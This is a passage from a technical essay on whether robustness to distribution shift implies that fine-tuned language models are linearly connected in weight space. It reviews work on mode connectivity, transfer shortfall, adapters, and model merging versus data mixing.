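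Qin and colleagues call two models connected if there is no significant loss barrier or drop in performance along a path between them. They set no threshold for a significant drop because they considered their results clear enough without one. They also take such a path to reflect a "high overlap of task knowledge". This is a larger claim, because the path is a property of the models' weights, and two models can be connected without sharing knowledge, or the reverse.

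### Four things that two models can share

A toy sentiment classifier helps to distinguish the possibilities. It computes the score u·x₁ + v·x₂ and labels a review positive if the score is above zero. The input x₁ is +1 if the reviewer's adjectives are favourable and −1 if they are not. The input x₂ is +1 if the reviewer mentions a high star rating and −1 if the rating is low. The base model has u = v = 0. In ordinary reviews the adjectives and the stars always agree, so an adjective model with weights (u, v) = (1, 0) and a star model with weights (0, 1) both label every such review correctly.

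| What the models share | Meaning | A case where they share this but not something else |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | They give the same answers on a chosen set of texts | The adjective model and the star model agree on every ordinary review but use different strategies |
| Strategy | They rely on the same features of the text | Two copies of a network with their neurons in a different order work identically, but a loss barrier may separate them |
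| Region of weight space | They are linearly connected or, more strictly, lie in one basin | Every mixture of the adjective model and the star model labels ordinary reviews correctly, but their task vectors are at right angles |
| Directions | Their changes from the base model, or their activations, lie along the same few directions | Models with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have moved along the same axis and give opposite answers |

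Whether two models share behaviour depends on which texts they are given. If a sarcastic reviewer calls a film a triumph and gives it one star, the adjective model labels the review positive and the star model labels it negative.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of comparing networks and divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers produce. Networks with similar outputs can have different activations. If the outputs differ, the activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the disagreement. Anyone comparing activations must also decide which differences to ignore. For example, rotating all of a model's activations by 90 degrees preserves the distances between the activations for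 different texts, so many measures treat the rotated version as identical, even though no individual direction still matches.

Networks can produce identical outputs from very different activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden activations but leaves every output the same. To illustrate this, they chose weights that still solved the task perfectly but whose hidden activations for a set of items, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant.

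### The argument in three steps

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. A model fine-tuned on dataset A does well on dataset B.
2. So that model and a model fine-tuned on B both have low loss on B.
3. So the two models are connected.

The conclusion is about a region of weight space. Even if the argument works, we need further premises to conclude that the models share a strategy or have changed in the same directions.

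Inferring low loss from good performance is mostly sound, but accuracy does not determine loss. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 5% of reviews. On those reviews, one gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.001. With the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, the mistakes add about 0.05 to the first model's average loss and 0.35 to the second's. Models with equal accuracy can therefore be at quite different heights in B's landscape.

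The model fine-tuned on A will also rarely be at a minimum of B's loss, because training stops when changing the weights no longer does much to improve performance on A, even if it could still improve performance on B. This is not a problem for the argument, which only needs B's loss to be low at that point. But the argument covers only B's loss landscape. Showing that the path is also good for A requires repeating the argument with the datasets swapped, and robustness in one direction does not guarantee robustness in the other.

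### Measuring transfer against the right model

The generalisation gap is the wrong measure of how well the model fine-tuned on A does on B. It compares that model's scores on two different datasets, whereas the second step of the argument compares two models on one dataset. The transfer shortfall makes the comparison that the argument needs:

transfer shortfall = score on B of the model fine-tuned on B − score on B of the model fine-tuned on A.

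Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, described a measure of this kind, transfer loss, as the standard metric in their field. Transfer loss is the transferred model's error minus that of a simple baseline trained and tested on B. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, defined the shortfall described above and called it the target drop. They called the generalisation gap the source drop.

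Calderon and colleagues explain the difference with a thought experiment. A model fine-tuned on A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its gap is 15 points each time. A model fine-tuned on B scores 80 on B, and a model fine-tuned on C scores 70 on C. The transfer shortfall is then 5 points on B and −5 on C, where the outsider does better than the model trained for the job. The two measures differ by the difference between the in-distribution scores:

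generalisation gap = transfer shortfall + (score of the A model on A − score of the B model on B).

Hendrycks and colleagues reported gaps, but the shortfall can be calculated for several pairs of datasets because they fine-tuned models on each dataset and tested them on both. In the table below, the older model is the LSTM with word2vec, except in the two reading-comprehension rows (CNN and the Daily Mail), where it is DocQA. The last two rows are in points of correlation multiplied by 100.

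| Fine-tuning text → test text | Gap, BERT Base | Shortfall, BERT Base | Shortfall, RoBERTa | Shortfall, older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 23.8 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | −3.6 | 1.4 | −1.5 | 2.1 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 17.1 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 48.6 |
| News paraphrases → headlines | 5.8 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 55.9 |

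On IMDb, the shortfall shows the advantage of pretrained Transformers more clearly than the gap does. The ConvNet with GloVe has a slightly smaller gap from SST-2 to IMDb than BERT Base, but its shortfall is 10.0 points, more than twice BERT Base's.

In reading comprehension, by contrast, the advantage nearly disappears. DocQA, which is not a Transformer, falls short by 1.1 points on the Daily Mail, about the same as BERT Base or RoBERTa. With only one score per model and pairing, differences of half a point mean little. DocQA scored only about 30 on the Daily Mail whichever newspaper it had trained on, so a model can have a small shortfall and still perform poorly.

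The same caution applies to sentiment. A bag-of-words model trained on IMDb scores only 2.3 points lower on SST-2 than one trained on SST-2 itself, a smaller shortfall than for BERT Base, BERT Large or RoBERTa. But the bag-of-words model trained on SST-2 scores just 80.6%, so the shortfall is measured against a low baseline. The argument requires both a small shortfall and good performance from the model fine-tuned on B.

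The rows for headlines and news paraphrases show that the gap can overstate or understate how much performance is lost by training on a different distribution. BERT Base trained on headlines scores 17 points lower on paraphrases, but about half of that drop comes from the paraphrases being harder, since a BERT Base trained on paraphrases also scores lower on them than the headline-trained model does on headlines. When the model is trained on paraphrases and tested on headlines, the gap is only 5.8 points, but it scores 14.0 points below the model trained on headlines.

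The 2020 MNLI results cannot be used for this calculation because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned only on telephone conversations. Calderon and colleagues later supplied the missing results by fine-tuning on each of five MNLI genres in turn. RoBERTa-large's F1 score, which like accuracy runs up to 100, fell by 1.5 points on average when the genre changed, and its worst shortfall was 2.9 points. For reviews of various products and of airlines, its average loss was 3.0 points, but the worst shortfall was 19.8. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, which concerns opinions about particular features of a product or service, the average loss was 23.9 points. The premise that a model fine-tuned on A does well on B is therefore true of many pairs of datasets and clearly false of others.

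Calderon and colleagues also found that differences in difficulty between MNLI genres accounted for 83% of the variation in fine-tuned models' generalisation gaps, but only 6% of the variation in their shortfalls. In that case, most of the variation in the gap is irrelevant to whether two models are alike.

### From two low points to a straight path

The final step follows if B's loss is convex along the line between the models. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, use the standard definition, in which a function of many variables is convex if it is convex along every straight line. On the line from θ_A to θ_B, this means that for every α from 0 to 1

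L_B((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) ≤ (1−α)L_B(θ_A) + αL_B(θ_B).

The mixture's loss, on the left side, is at most the weighted average of the two models' losses, on the right, so the barrier is zero. For example, if the models have losses of 0.35 and 0.25 on B, the halfway mixture's loss is at most 0.30.

If the loss is convex, however, robustness adds little to the argument. The inequality holds even if the model fine-tuned on A is useless on B. Good transfer ensures that the loss is low at both ends of the path, but convexity alone removes the barrier. This happens in linear probing, which trains only the head. The usual classification loss is convex in the head's weights, so any two heads on the same frozen features are linearly connected on any dataset, even if one is good and the other labels every review backwards.

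Once fine-tuning also changes the layers below the head, the loss is no longer convex in general, and two low points can have high ground between them. A variant of the earlier two-neuron network allows an exact calculation. Let

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) = (1, −1, 1, −1), the first neuron passes on positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and f(x) = x for every x. With weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), the neurons have exchanged roles and again f(x) = x.

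Moving along the line between these networks multiplies every weight of the first by 1 − 2α, so the mixture computes (1 − 2α)²·x. For the test inputs x = 1 and x = −1, with x itself as the correct answer, the average squared error is 0 at α = 0, 0.5625 at α = 0.25, and 1 at the midpoint, where all four weights and the output are zero. The error then falls symmetrically back to 0 at α = 1.

These two networks give the same output on every possible input, so the transfer shortfall is zero on any dataset, which is the strongest possible robustness result. They also share a strategy, with one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones, but they aren't linearly connected.

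Large networks behave in a similar way. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the straight line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to meet a high loss barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet50, a common image network.

A transformer's attention weights can also be changed without affecting its output. Attention layers draw information from other words in a passage, and they compare words by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Reversing the sign of all the query and key weights leaves these products unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but the average of the original and reversed weights is zero. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, describe the general rule for the original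 transformer design: any invertible linear transformation of the queries leaves the output unchanged if the keys undergo a matching inverse transformation. Rotary position encodings, which many recent models use to represent word order, permit far fewer such transformations.

Two solutions can both perform well without any low-loss path between them, even a curved one. The network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x computes f(x) = x whenever w₁w₂ = 1, so the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both work perfectly. But any continuous path between them takes w₁ through zero, where the output is zero for every x. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that the solutions of wider linear networks can also form disconnected sets, and that reordering the neurons can move a solution from one set to another.

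### The reply from a shared base model

Mirror-image networks of this kind are unlikely to come from the same base model because, as Crisostomi noted, pretraining has already fixed which neuron does what. Two fine-tuned models inherit the same ordering of neurons, so averaging them combines neurons that do the same job. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) similarly argues that interpolation should work better between fine-tuned models than between independently trained ones, because fine-tuned models share a long training history and differ only in the last adaptation. It adds that this does not guarantee success for arbitrary pairs.

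There is some direct evidence that the ordering of neurons survives fine-tuning. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment on two copies of RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on different emotion classification datasets. Matching neurons by their weights paired every neuron with the one in the same position in the other model, but matching them by their activations did not. The first result shows that fine-tuning changed the weights too little for any other pairing to match better, but not that each neuron kept its function. The mismatch in activations could mean that some functions had changed, or only that several neurons responded so similarly that the method mispaired them.

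The reply assumes that pretraining went far enough to settle each neuron's role. A common starting point is not enough, since Frankle and colleagues' image networks began with identical random weights and still usually ended up with barriers between them. The reply also assumes that fine-tuning is gentle enough to preserve those roles, which is less certain with long training or large steps. It covers only the parts of the network that came from the base model, because new heads and other added modules may start from different random values in each run.

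Reordering neurons deals with only one cause of barriers between networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed pairs of good networks, rather than finding them through ordinary training, that no reordering can connect by a straight path of low loss. They conclude that linear connection depends on how networks are trained as well as on their design. This is encouraging for fine-tuned models, but their connection has to be tested by experiment because the loss function does not guarantee it.

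More importantly, the reply changes the argument so that it no longer depends on robustness. The reason to expect a connection is now that the two models share a base and have stayed close to it, and this applies whether or not the model fine-tuned on A does well on B. Robustness can still be evidence of a connection if pairs that transfer well are connected more often than pairs that do not.

### Robustness as evidence

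How useful a clue it is depends on how often models would transfer well without shared structure. Let S stand for the claim that two models share structure in one of the four senses, and R for the observation that the model fine-tuned on A does well on B. Bayes' theorem gives

P(S | R) = P(R | S)·P(S) / [P(R | S)·P(S) + P(R | not S)·P(not S)].

Suppose that shared structure (S) has a prior probability of 0.5, and that good transfer (R) has a probability of 0.9 if the models share structure and 0.6 if they don't. Then P(S | R) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, so observing good transfer raises the probability of shared structure from 50% to 60%. If good transfer had a probability of only 0.1 without shared structure, the probability would rise to 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on P(R | not S), which the robustness studies were not designed to measure.

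With the original numbers, a failure to transfer would be much stronger evidence than a success, because good OOD scores are likely with or without shared structure. A failure would lower the probability of S from 50% to 20%, since poor transfer is four times as likely without shared structure as with it.

Several rival explanations make P(R | not S) high. One is that B is nearly the same as A, so almost any competent model will transfer, as the ordinary ConvNets did between restaurant cuisines. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a bag of words on reviews of American restaurants and tested it on reviews of Chinese ones. Its accuracy dropped by 4.8 points, but it still did slightly better than a bag of words trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants. Testing a model on many such pairs adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same explanation covers them all.

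An easy task has a similar effect. Reviewers express approval through adjectives, ratings and recommendations all at once, so models can rely on different cues and still agree on most reviews. The adjective model and the star model represent real models that score equally but use different shortcuts.

The third rival is that both models are close to the correct function. Two people who get nearly every answer right in a quiz will give nearly the same answers, even if they learned the facts from different books. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image recognition, gives the arithmetic: two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. To detect anything beyond this, one has to ask whether the models fail on the same items. The usual statistic is

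κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is the one that accuracy alone would produce. If the two observers agreed on 95% of items instead of 90.5%, κ would be about 0.47. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to answers, and not only their final choices.

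The 2020 scores barely constrain κ. On IMDb, BERT Base was right 87.5% of the time after training on SST-2 and 91.8% after training on IMDb. If the two models never erred on the same review, they would agree on 79.3% of reviews. If the weaker model also erred on every review the better one got wrong, they would agree on 95.7%. Independent errors would give 81.4% agreement, so κ could be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.77. The transfer shortfall of 4.3 points fixes only the smallest possible disagreement between the models.

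The link may be even weaker for activations. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise forced the activations to reflect the structure of the task. Robustness to noise in the weights did, because it ruled out the solutions that allow arbitrary patterns such as the elephant. Their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. Test scores on new text measure how a model responds to different inputs with its weights fixed. Interpolation changes the weights, so it can reveal differences between models that no set of test scores would.

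## Straight lines between models trained on different data

Qin and colleagues tested directly for a connection by fine-tuning pairs of models on different data and scoring the mixtures between them. Scores did not drop sharply between fully fine-tuned models, whether the two training sets came from one source or two. With two sources, though, the models are connected only in a fairly weak sense, and the connection doesn't seem to depend on how well either model transfers. Tests on larger models in 2026 gave broadly similar results.

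### Two halves of one dataset

Qin and colleagues used T5-base for most of the experiments. They ran each test of 24 evenly spaced mixtures three times with different seeds and averaged the results. Some datasets had no test set, so they pooled each dataset's examples and re-split them into training, development and test sets in a ratio of about 8:1:1.

They began with models that differed only in the order of the training examples. On MNLI, the mixtures were about as good as the ends. After 10,000 training steps the better end scored 85.9% and the best mixture 86.0%, and after 50,000 steps the figures were 87.5% and 87.9%. (They chose the best mixture on the development set, so luck on the test set doesn't explain the difference.)

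Qin and colleagues next split the MNLI training data into two equal, non-overlapping halves and fine-tuned one copy of T5 on each. Again there was no notable drop along the line. They concluded that the connection does not come from memorising particular examples and that it reflects shared knowledge of the task. The first conclusion follows, but the second is less certain, because both halves contain the same genres and accidental regularities. The two models might equally share a shortcut, such as counting the words that two sentences have in common. Because a random split is not a distribution shift, the experiment is best seen as a control that shows what the line looks like when the source of the data stays the same.

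### Adapters and the starting point

Qin and colleagues repeated these tests with adapters, small modules inserted into a network and trained while the pretrained weights stay fixed. This adjusted about 2.4% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Adapter models trained on the two halves of MNLI were well connected, and changing the order of the examples caused only a slight dip. But when the adapters started from different random values, performance dropped sharply in the middle of the line.

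Full fine-tuning showed no such drop from different starting points, but the comparison is uneven. Fine-tuning T5 adds no new head, so Qin and colleagues varied the starting point by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 to the pretrained weights. The two runs therefore started from almost the same point, whereas the two sets of adapter weights were drawn separately at random.

They suggested that having more adjustable weights makes models easier to connect. *Task Vector Descent* similarly lists the surplus of weights in large models as a reason to expect straight paths. But adapters that differed only in data order were connected, even though they had just as few weights. The starting point therefore looks more important than the number of weights. This fits Yao and colleagues' observation that straight-line connections usually appear when the networks share the early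 part of their training or when one network has been rearranged to match the other. Adapters with different random starts meet neither condition.

A curve did connect the adapter models that a straight line could not. Qin and colleagues used a path with one adjustable bend,

φ(α) = (1−α)²θ_A + 2α(1−α)θ + α²θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the two solutions and θ is a third set of weights that pulls the path towards itself. They set θ to the midpoint of the two solutions, which makes the path straight, and then trained it for up to 10,000 steps to lower the average loss along the path. The resulting curve had no significant drop in performance. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, report the same contrast for separately pretrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model: a substantial barrier on the straight line, and low loss on a trained curve.

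The failure of the straight line is more informative than the curve, which reveals little about any particular pair, as with the image networks of Garipov and colleagues. These adapter models had the same frozen base, training data and task, and both did the task well, yet they were not linearly connected. Good performance on the same data was not enough to guarantee a linear connection, as in the example of the two networks with exchanged neurons.

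### Two datasets for one task

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of a real change of source by fine-tuning T5 on two pairs of datasets. They used MNLI and ANLI for NLI, and Rotten Tomatoes (short extracts from film reviews) and Yelp Polarity (customer reviews) for sentiment. They scored each mixture on both datasets in the pair.

Along the line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy fell almost steadily on MNLI and rose almost steadily on ANLI. No point on the line performed significantly worse than both ends. Qin and colleagues give this pair as an example of what they found for both tasks.

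The models in each pair differed in learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, as well as data. Qin and colleagues list a learning rate twice as high for ANLI as for MNLI and ten times as high for Yelp as for Rotten Tomatoes. These extra differences make the absence of a valley somewhat more impressive.

Whether such models count as connected depends on the standard. Suppose the MNLI model scores 86% on MNLI and the ANLI model scores 66%, so their average is 76%. The table shows which standards four possible scores for the halfway mixture would meet.

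| Halfway mixture on MNLI | Close to the better end? | At least the weighted average? | No worse than the worse end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 77% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 68% | No | No | Yes |
| 58% | No | No | No |

Researchers use both of the last two standards. *Self-Soupervision* (2026), a study of averaging image models, requires every mixture to be at least as accurate as the weighted average of the two ends. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) applies the same standard to loss and also requires the two ends to have comparable losses. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes a model that answers directly with one that reasons first, and measures the barrier from the worse end.

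Qin and colleagues' result for MNLI and ANLI is closest to the most lenient standard, which requires only that accuracy never drop below both ends of the line. Accuracy that only falls along the line always meets this standard, however unevenly it falls. It could drop from 86% to 67% in the first tenth of the line, then fall slowly to 66% over the rest, and still meet the standard.

Qin and colleagues set no threshold, which is reasonable for the two halves of MNLI because the line is nearly flat and every standard leads to the same conclusion. For different datasets, the choice of standard matters more than the exact threshold. Qin and colleagues also consider the scores at the ends of the line. They call models for MNLI and SST-2 disconnected because each scores close to chance on the other's task.

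### Connection without good transfer

If robustness explained the connection, each model in a connected pair should do well on the other's data. This is doubtful for MNLI and ANLI. Qin and colleagues give the endpoint scores only as points on a graph, but other studies suggest that transfer is likely to be poor. RoBERTa and the large T5 both scored close to chance on ANLI's official test sets after training that included MNLI. The smaller, base-sized T5 would probably do no better.

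Qin and colleagues used a somewhat easier test set than the official ones. They pooled ANLI and split it again, so most of their test examples came from its original training set, which also includes examples that the model under attack had answered correctly. Their MNLI model may therefore have scored well above chance. But accuracy on ANLI rose along almost the whole line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, so the MNLI model was still the worse of the two on ANLI.

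Transfer between the two sentiment datasets was probably much better. SST-2 takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes extracts, and the small DeBERTa that Kannangara and Dutta trained on SST-2 lost little accuracy on Yelp.

So one pair probably transfers well and the other poorly, yet neither has a valley. These results are therefore no evidence that pairs with good transfer are more likely to be connected. Two pairs are very few, though, and under a stricter standard one might count as connected and the other not. A much better test would be to compare the midpoint with the weighted average for a few dozen pairs and plot the difference against the transfer shortfall.

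### What the mixtures get wrong

Qin and colleagues also tracked individual training examples along the line from MNLI to ANLI, at the two ends and four mixtures between them. They counted an MNLI example as newly forgotten if one point on the line classified it correctly and the next did not. Few forgotten examples were classified correctly again at later points.

They then asked whether the forgotten examples were easy or hard. For this they used records of how the MNLI model had learned each example over eight passes through the data (20 for ANLI). An example's confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its correct label,

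μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i),

where E is the number of passes and p_e is the model's probability after pass e. Its variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. If the correct label gets 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 over three passes, confidence is 0.94 and variability 0.03, so the example is easy. With 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, confidence is 0.40 and variability 0.22, which marks a hard or ambiguous example.

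From the MNLI end to the ANLI end, the mixtures stopped answering the hard MNLI examples correctly before the easier ones, and started answering the easy ANLI examples correctly before the hard ones. Qin and colleagues describe this as the model forgetting knowledge of the source data while absorbing knowledge of the target data, using correct answers on training examples as a rough measure of knowledge.

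A simpler explanation for the order of forgetting may be that the preference for the correct label fades gradually along the line, so the examples that the model only just got right flip first and the clear ones last. This would happen whichever features of the text the two models relied on, so the order does not show that they share a strategy. Although the path between the two solutions has no valley, they give different answers on many of the same texts. By the end of the line, the model got wrong even some MNLI examples that the other model had learned easily.

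### Different data before fine-tuning

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, varied the pretraining data. They continued pretraining RoBERTa-base on biomedical papers, then on Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, for 12,500 steps each, and saved a copy after every stage. They fine-tuned the original and each copy on ChemProt, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, and interpolated between the fine-tuned models.

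Performance dipped only slightly near the midpoint. The dip was larger for the copy that had finished with Amazon reviews than for the one that had gone on to computer science and news, even though the second had trained twice as long, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount of extra training. The team also pretrained another RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned it on ChemProt. Performance fell sharply on the line between this model and the original. As with the adapters, two models that learned the same task from different starting points were not connected.

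### Diffract: larger models and wider domains

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, ran a similar test on OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They further trained copies of the same base model on mathematics, code, instructions or ordinary web text, then mixed the copies' weights in steps of one tenth. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, they used 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per domain. For a model with 13 billion weights, they used 10 billion tokens each of mathematics and instructions.

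This is continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning, so the models learn to predict the next token of a large body of text, without a labelled task such as sentiment. The domains are further apart than two collections of reviews. The base models were poor at mathematics, and a larger share of mathematics in the further training usually lowered scores on general language tests. The experiment therefore tests whether two specialist models can be mixed, not whether one classifier works on text from another source.

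Borodin and colleagues judged a mixture by plotting its score in one domain against its score in the other and comparing the point with the chord, the straight line between the two specialists. Suppose a mathematics model scores 70 on mathematics and 40 on reading, and an instruction model scores 10 and 60. A halfway mixture that scores 34 and 56 lies above the chord, because at 34 in mathematics the chord is at 52 in reading. But the mixture is still six points below the weighted average of 40 in mathematics. Lying above the chord is therefore a less strict test than matching the weighted average in both domains, but a much stricter one than requiring that no mixture score below both specialists in the same domain.

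The table gives the results for the lines from mathematics to instructions or web text. The third column compares the amount of each specialist's further training with the amount of pretraining.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Further training, relative to pretraining | Mixtures compared with the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 100% | Below |
| 1 billion | 400 billion | 5% | About level |
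| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 0.5% | Slightly above |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.5% | Clearly above |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 0.2% | Clearly above |

In their slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, Borodin and colleagues concluded that larger pretraining budgets enable this kind of connection. The trend is consistent, but other things changed with the budget. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the specialists shared only half of their training, because the further training was just as long, whereas after 4 trillion they shared almost all of it. The base models also came from different sources. Borodin and colleagues pretrained those up to 400 billion tokens themselves, repeating a 100-billion-token sample for the longest run, while the Allen Institute supplied those with 4 or 5 trillion. The comparison between models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights at 4 trillion tokens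 is cleaner, and it favours the larger model.

After mathematics training, the 1-billion-weight model solved 53% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the 7-billion-weight model solved 70%. On DROP, a reading test, they scored 23 and 44. Instruction training was meant to improve DROP scores, so these lines have reasonably strong models at both ends.

The lines to the code model are a weaker test because that model had little coding ability for a mixture to keep. Training on code raised the 1-billion-weight model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only from 4% to 9%. The lay summary of *Diffract* nonetheless gives the example of blending a mathematics expert and a code expert into one model that keeps both abilities.

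Borodin and colleagues also found that a single model trained on both domains beat the interpolated models at every model size and pretraining budget. The comparison favoured interpolation in one respect, because the joint model for mathematics and instructions saw 10 billion tokens of each, while the two specialists being interpolated saw 20 billion each. Mixtures above the chord may be better than a simple trade-off between the specialists but still worse than a model trained on both domains together.

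### Mixing weights and mixing data

There is a mathematical reason why the two methods should give similar models when the further training is short. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, compare them with a Taylor expansion around the base model. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two datasets, which give the direction of the first training step, and let H₁ and H₂ describe how those gradients change as the weights move. With step size η and T steps, a model trained on a share λ of the first dataset and 1−λ of the second moves, to first order, by

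−ηT[λg₁ + (1−λ)g₂].

Training one model on each dataset and averaging them with weights λ and 1−λ gives exactly the same expression. The methods differ only in the next term. For two datasets, subtracting one expansion from the other leaves

½(ηT)² λ(1−λ)(H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂).

The difference between a mixture of two specialist models and a model trained on mixed data grows with the square of the amount of training. It vanishes if the two datasets initially pull the weights in the same direction, or if their losses curve in the same way. So when a model trained on mixed data would do well on both datasets, a mixture of two lightly trained specialists should do nearly as well.

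The derivation does not assume that a model trained on one dataset does well on the other. Similar datasets tend to have similar gradients, which should help transfer as well as connection, so the two may occur together because they share a cause. The approximation gets worse as training goes on, so Wang and colleagues recommend short runs for the specialists.

They tested it on a model with 8 billion weights, of which 1.4 billion are active at a time. They trained one copy on 25 billion tokens of mathematics and another on 25 billion tokens of code, and made nine mixtures of the two copies. They also trained nine models on data mixed in the same proportions. As the proportions changed, the mixtures' scores rose and fell with those of the trained models, with a consistent gap between them. The mixtures predicted which blend of data would work best, but not the exact score it would reach.

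Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, measured how much ability is lost in merging. They trained seven specialists from one 1.7-billion-parameter base model and compared merges of them with 96 models trained on 50 billion tokens of mixed data. When each specialist had trained on 50 billion tokens, the merges matched the jointly trained models on general tests but reached only 82% of their score in code and 73% in mathematics. A single model trained on 12 billion tokens of mixed data reached 74% in mathematics, so merging needed much more training data for a similar result. The losses were concentrated in skills the base model lacked.

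By contrast, Song and Utiyama (2026) report in *OptiMer* that their merges beat training on mixed data. They trained Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 further on 1 billion tokens from each domain and merged the resulting models with Google's instruction-tuned version. Then they tried 100 settings of the merging weights and kept the best. The scores below are averages over tests of language, mathematics and code.

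| Domains | Trained on an equal mix of data | Merged with equal weights | Merged with searched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, mathematics | 67.9 | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| Japanese, code | 67.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Japanese, Chinese, mathematics | 63.7 | 58.3 | 70.4 |

Part of the merges' advantage comes from comparing them with models trained jointly on an equal mix of data. That mix was a poor choice here, since a model further trained on Japanese alone averaged 70.2 after merging with the instruction-tuned version, about the same as the best searched merges. When Song and Utiyama used the searched weights as proportions for a new data mix, the jointly trained models improved to between 67.4 and 68.7, still below the searched merges.

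Merging with equal weights, the closest counterpart to the middle of a straight line, could fail badly. The equal merge for Japanese and mathematics solved 1.6% of the problems in MBPP, a test of basic programming, compared with 68.8% for the model trained on mixed data. Song and Utiyama found that such merges often wrote code with layout errors, such as missing indentation, that stop a program from running. Merges did well only in a narrow range of settings, with a large weight on the instruction-tuned model and small weights on the others. The best merges were therefore close to the instruction-tuned model, so their high scores do not show that all merges between the specialists perform well.

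## Regions of weight space and the averaging of models

Low loss along the lines between pairs of models does not prove that the whole group lies in one basin. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) therefore studied groups in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36 datasets, mostly with five seeds each, and found that models with a common base generally end up near one another when trained on similar data, and that the points between them are generally good models too. The second finding is weaker because they retrained part of each model before testing it. Work on averaging fine-tuned models, mostly in image recognition, shows that an average can outperform the individual models on new data, but chiefly when those models make different mistakes.

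### Clusters of task vectors

Gueta and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their task vectors,

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = τ_A·τ_B / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖).

The cosine similarity between two models' changes from the base model is 1 if both moved in the same direction, 0 if they moved at right angles and −1 if they moved in opposite directions, regardless of how far they moved. A cluster is therefore a group of models that changed in similar directions, which is not quite the same as a shared region. Ordinary distance between the models gave no clear clusters. Gueta and colleagues suspect this is because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to the data.

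For each of 12 datasets, they trained 20 models that differed only in seed. A clustering algorithm then sorted all the models into 12 groups without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy, and all but three matched perfectly. They also sorted models from several datasets per task into three groups, which matched the tasks (NLI, sentiment and topic classification) with 90% accuracy. One group contained all the NLI models and no others.

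The result for tasks is close to the evidence that the argument from robustness requires. The sentiment datasets included film reviews, product reviews, financial news and poems, yet most of the models trained on them had moved in similar directions. Sharing a source but not a task had a much weaker effect. Gueta and colleagues added a fourth family of datasets, all made of Twitter posts but with different tasks, such as detecting irony or predicting emoji. The algorithm recovered this family poorly, with an F1 score of about 30 out of 100, and it confused sentiment and topic models more often than before. Some datasets belong to two families at once, such as sentiment in Twitter posts, so the regions for sources may overlap with those for tasks. Alternatively, sources may have no regions of their own.

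Larger datasets usually mean longer training, so the clusters might have reflected the amount of data. To check this, Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned models on samples of between 200 and 3,000 examples from each of nine datasets. The models still grouped by dataset, with one exception, and not by sample size, so even a small sample largely determined the direction in which the weights moved.

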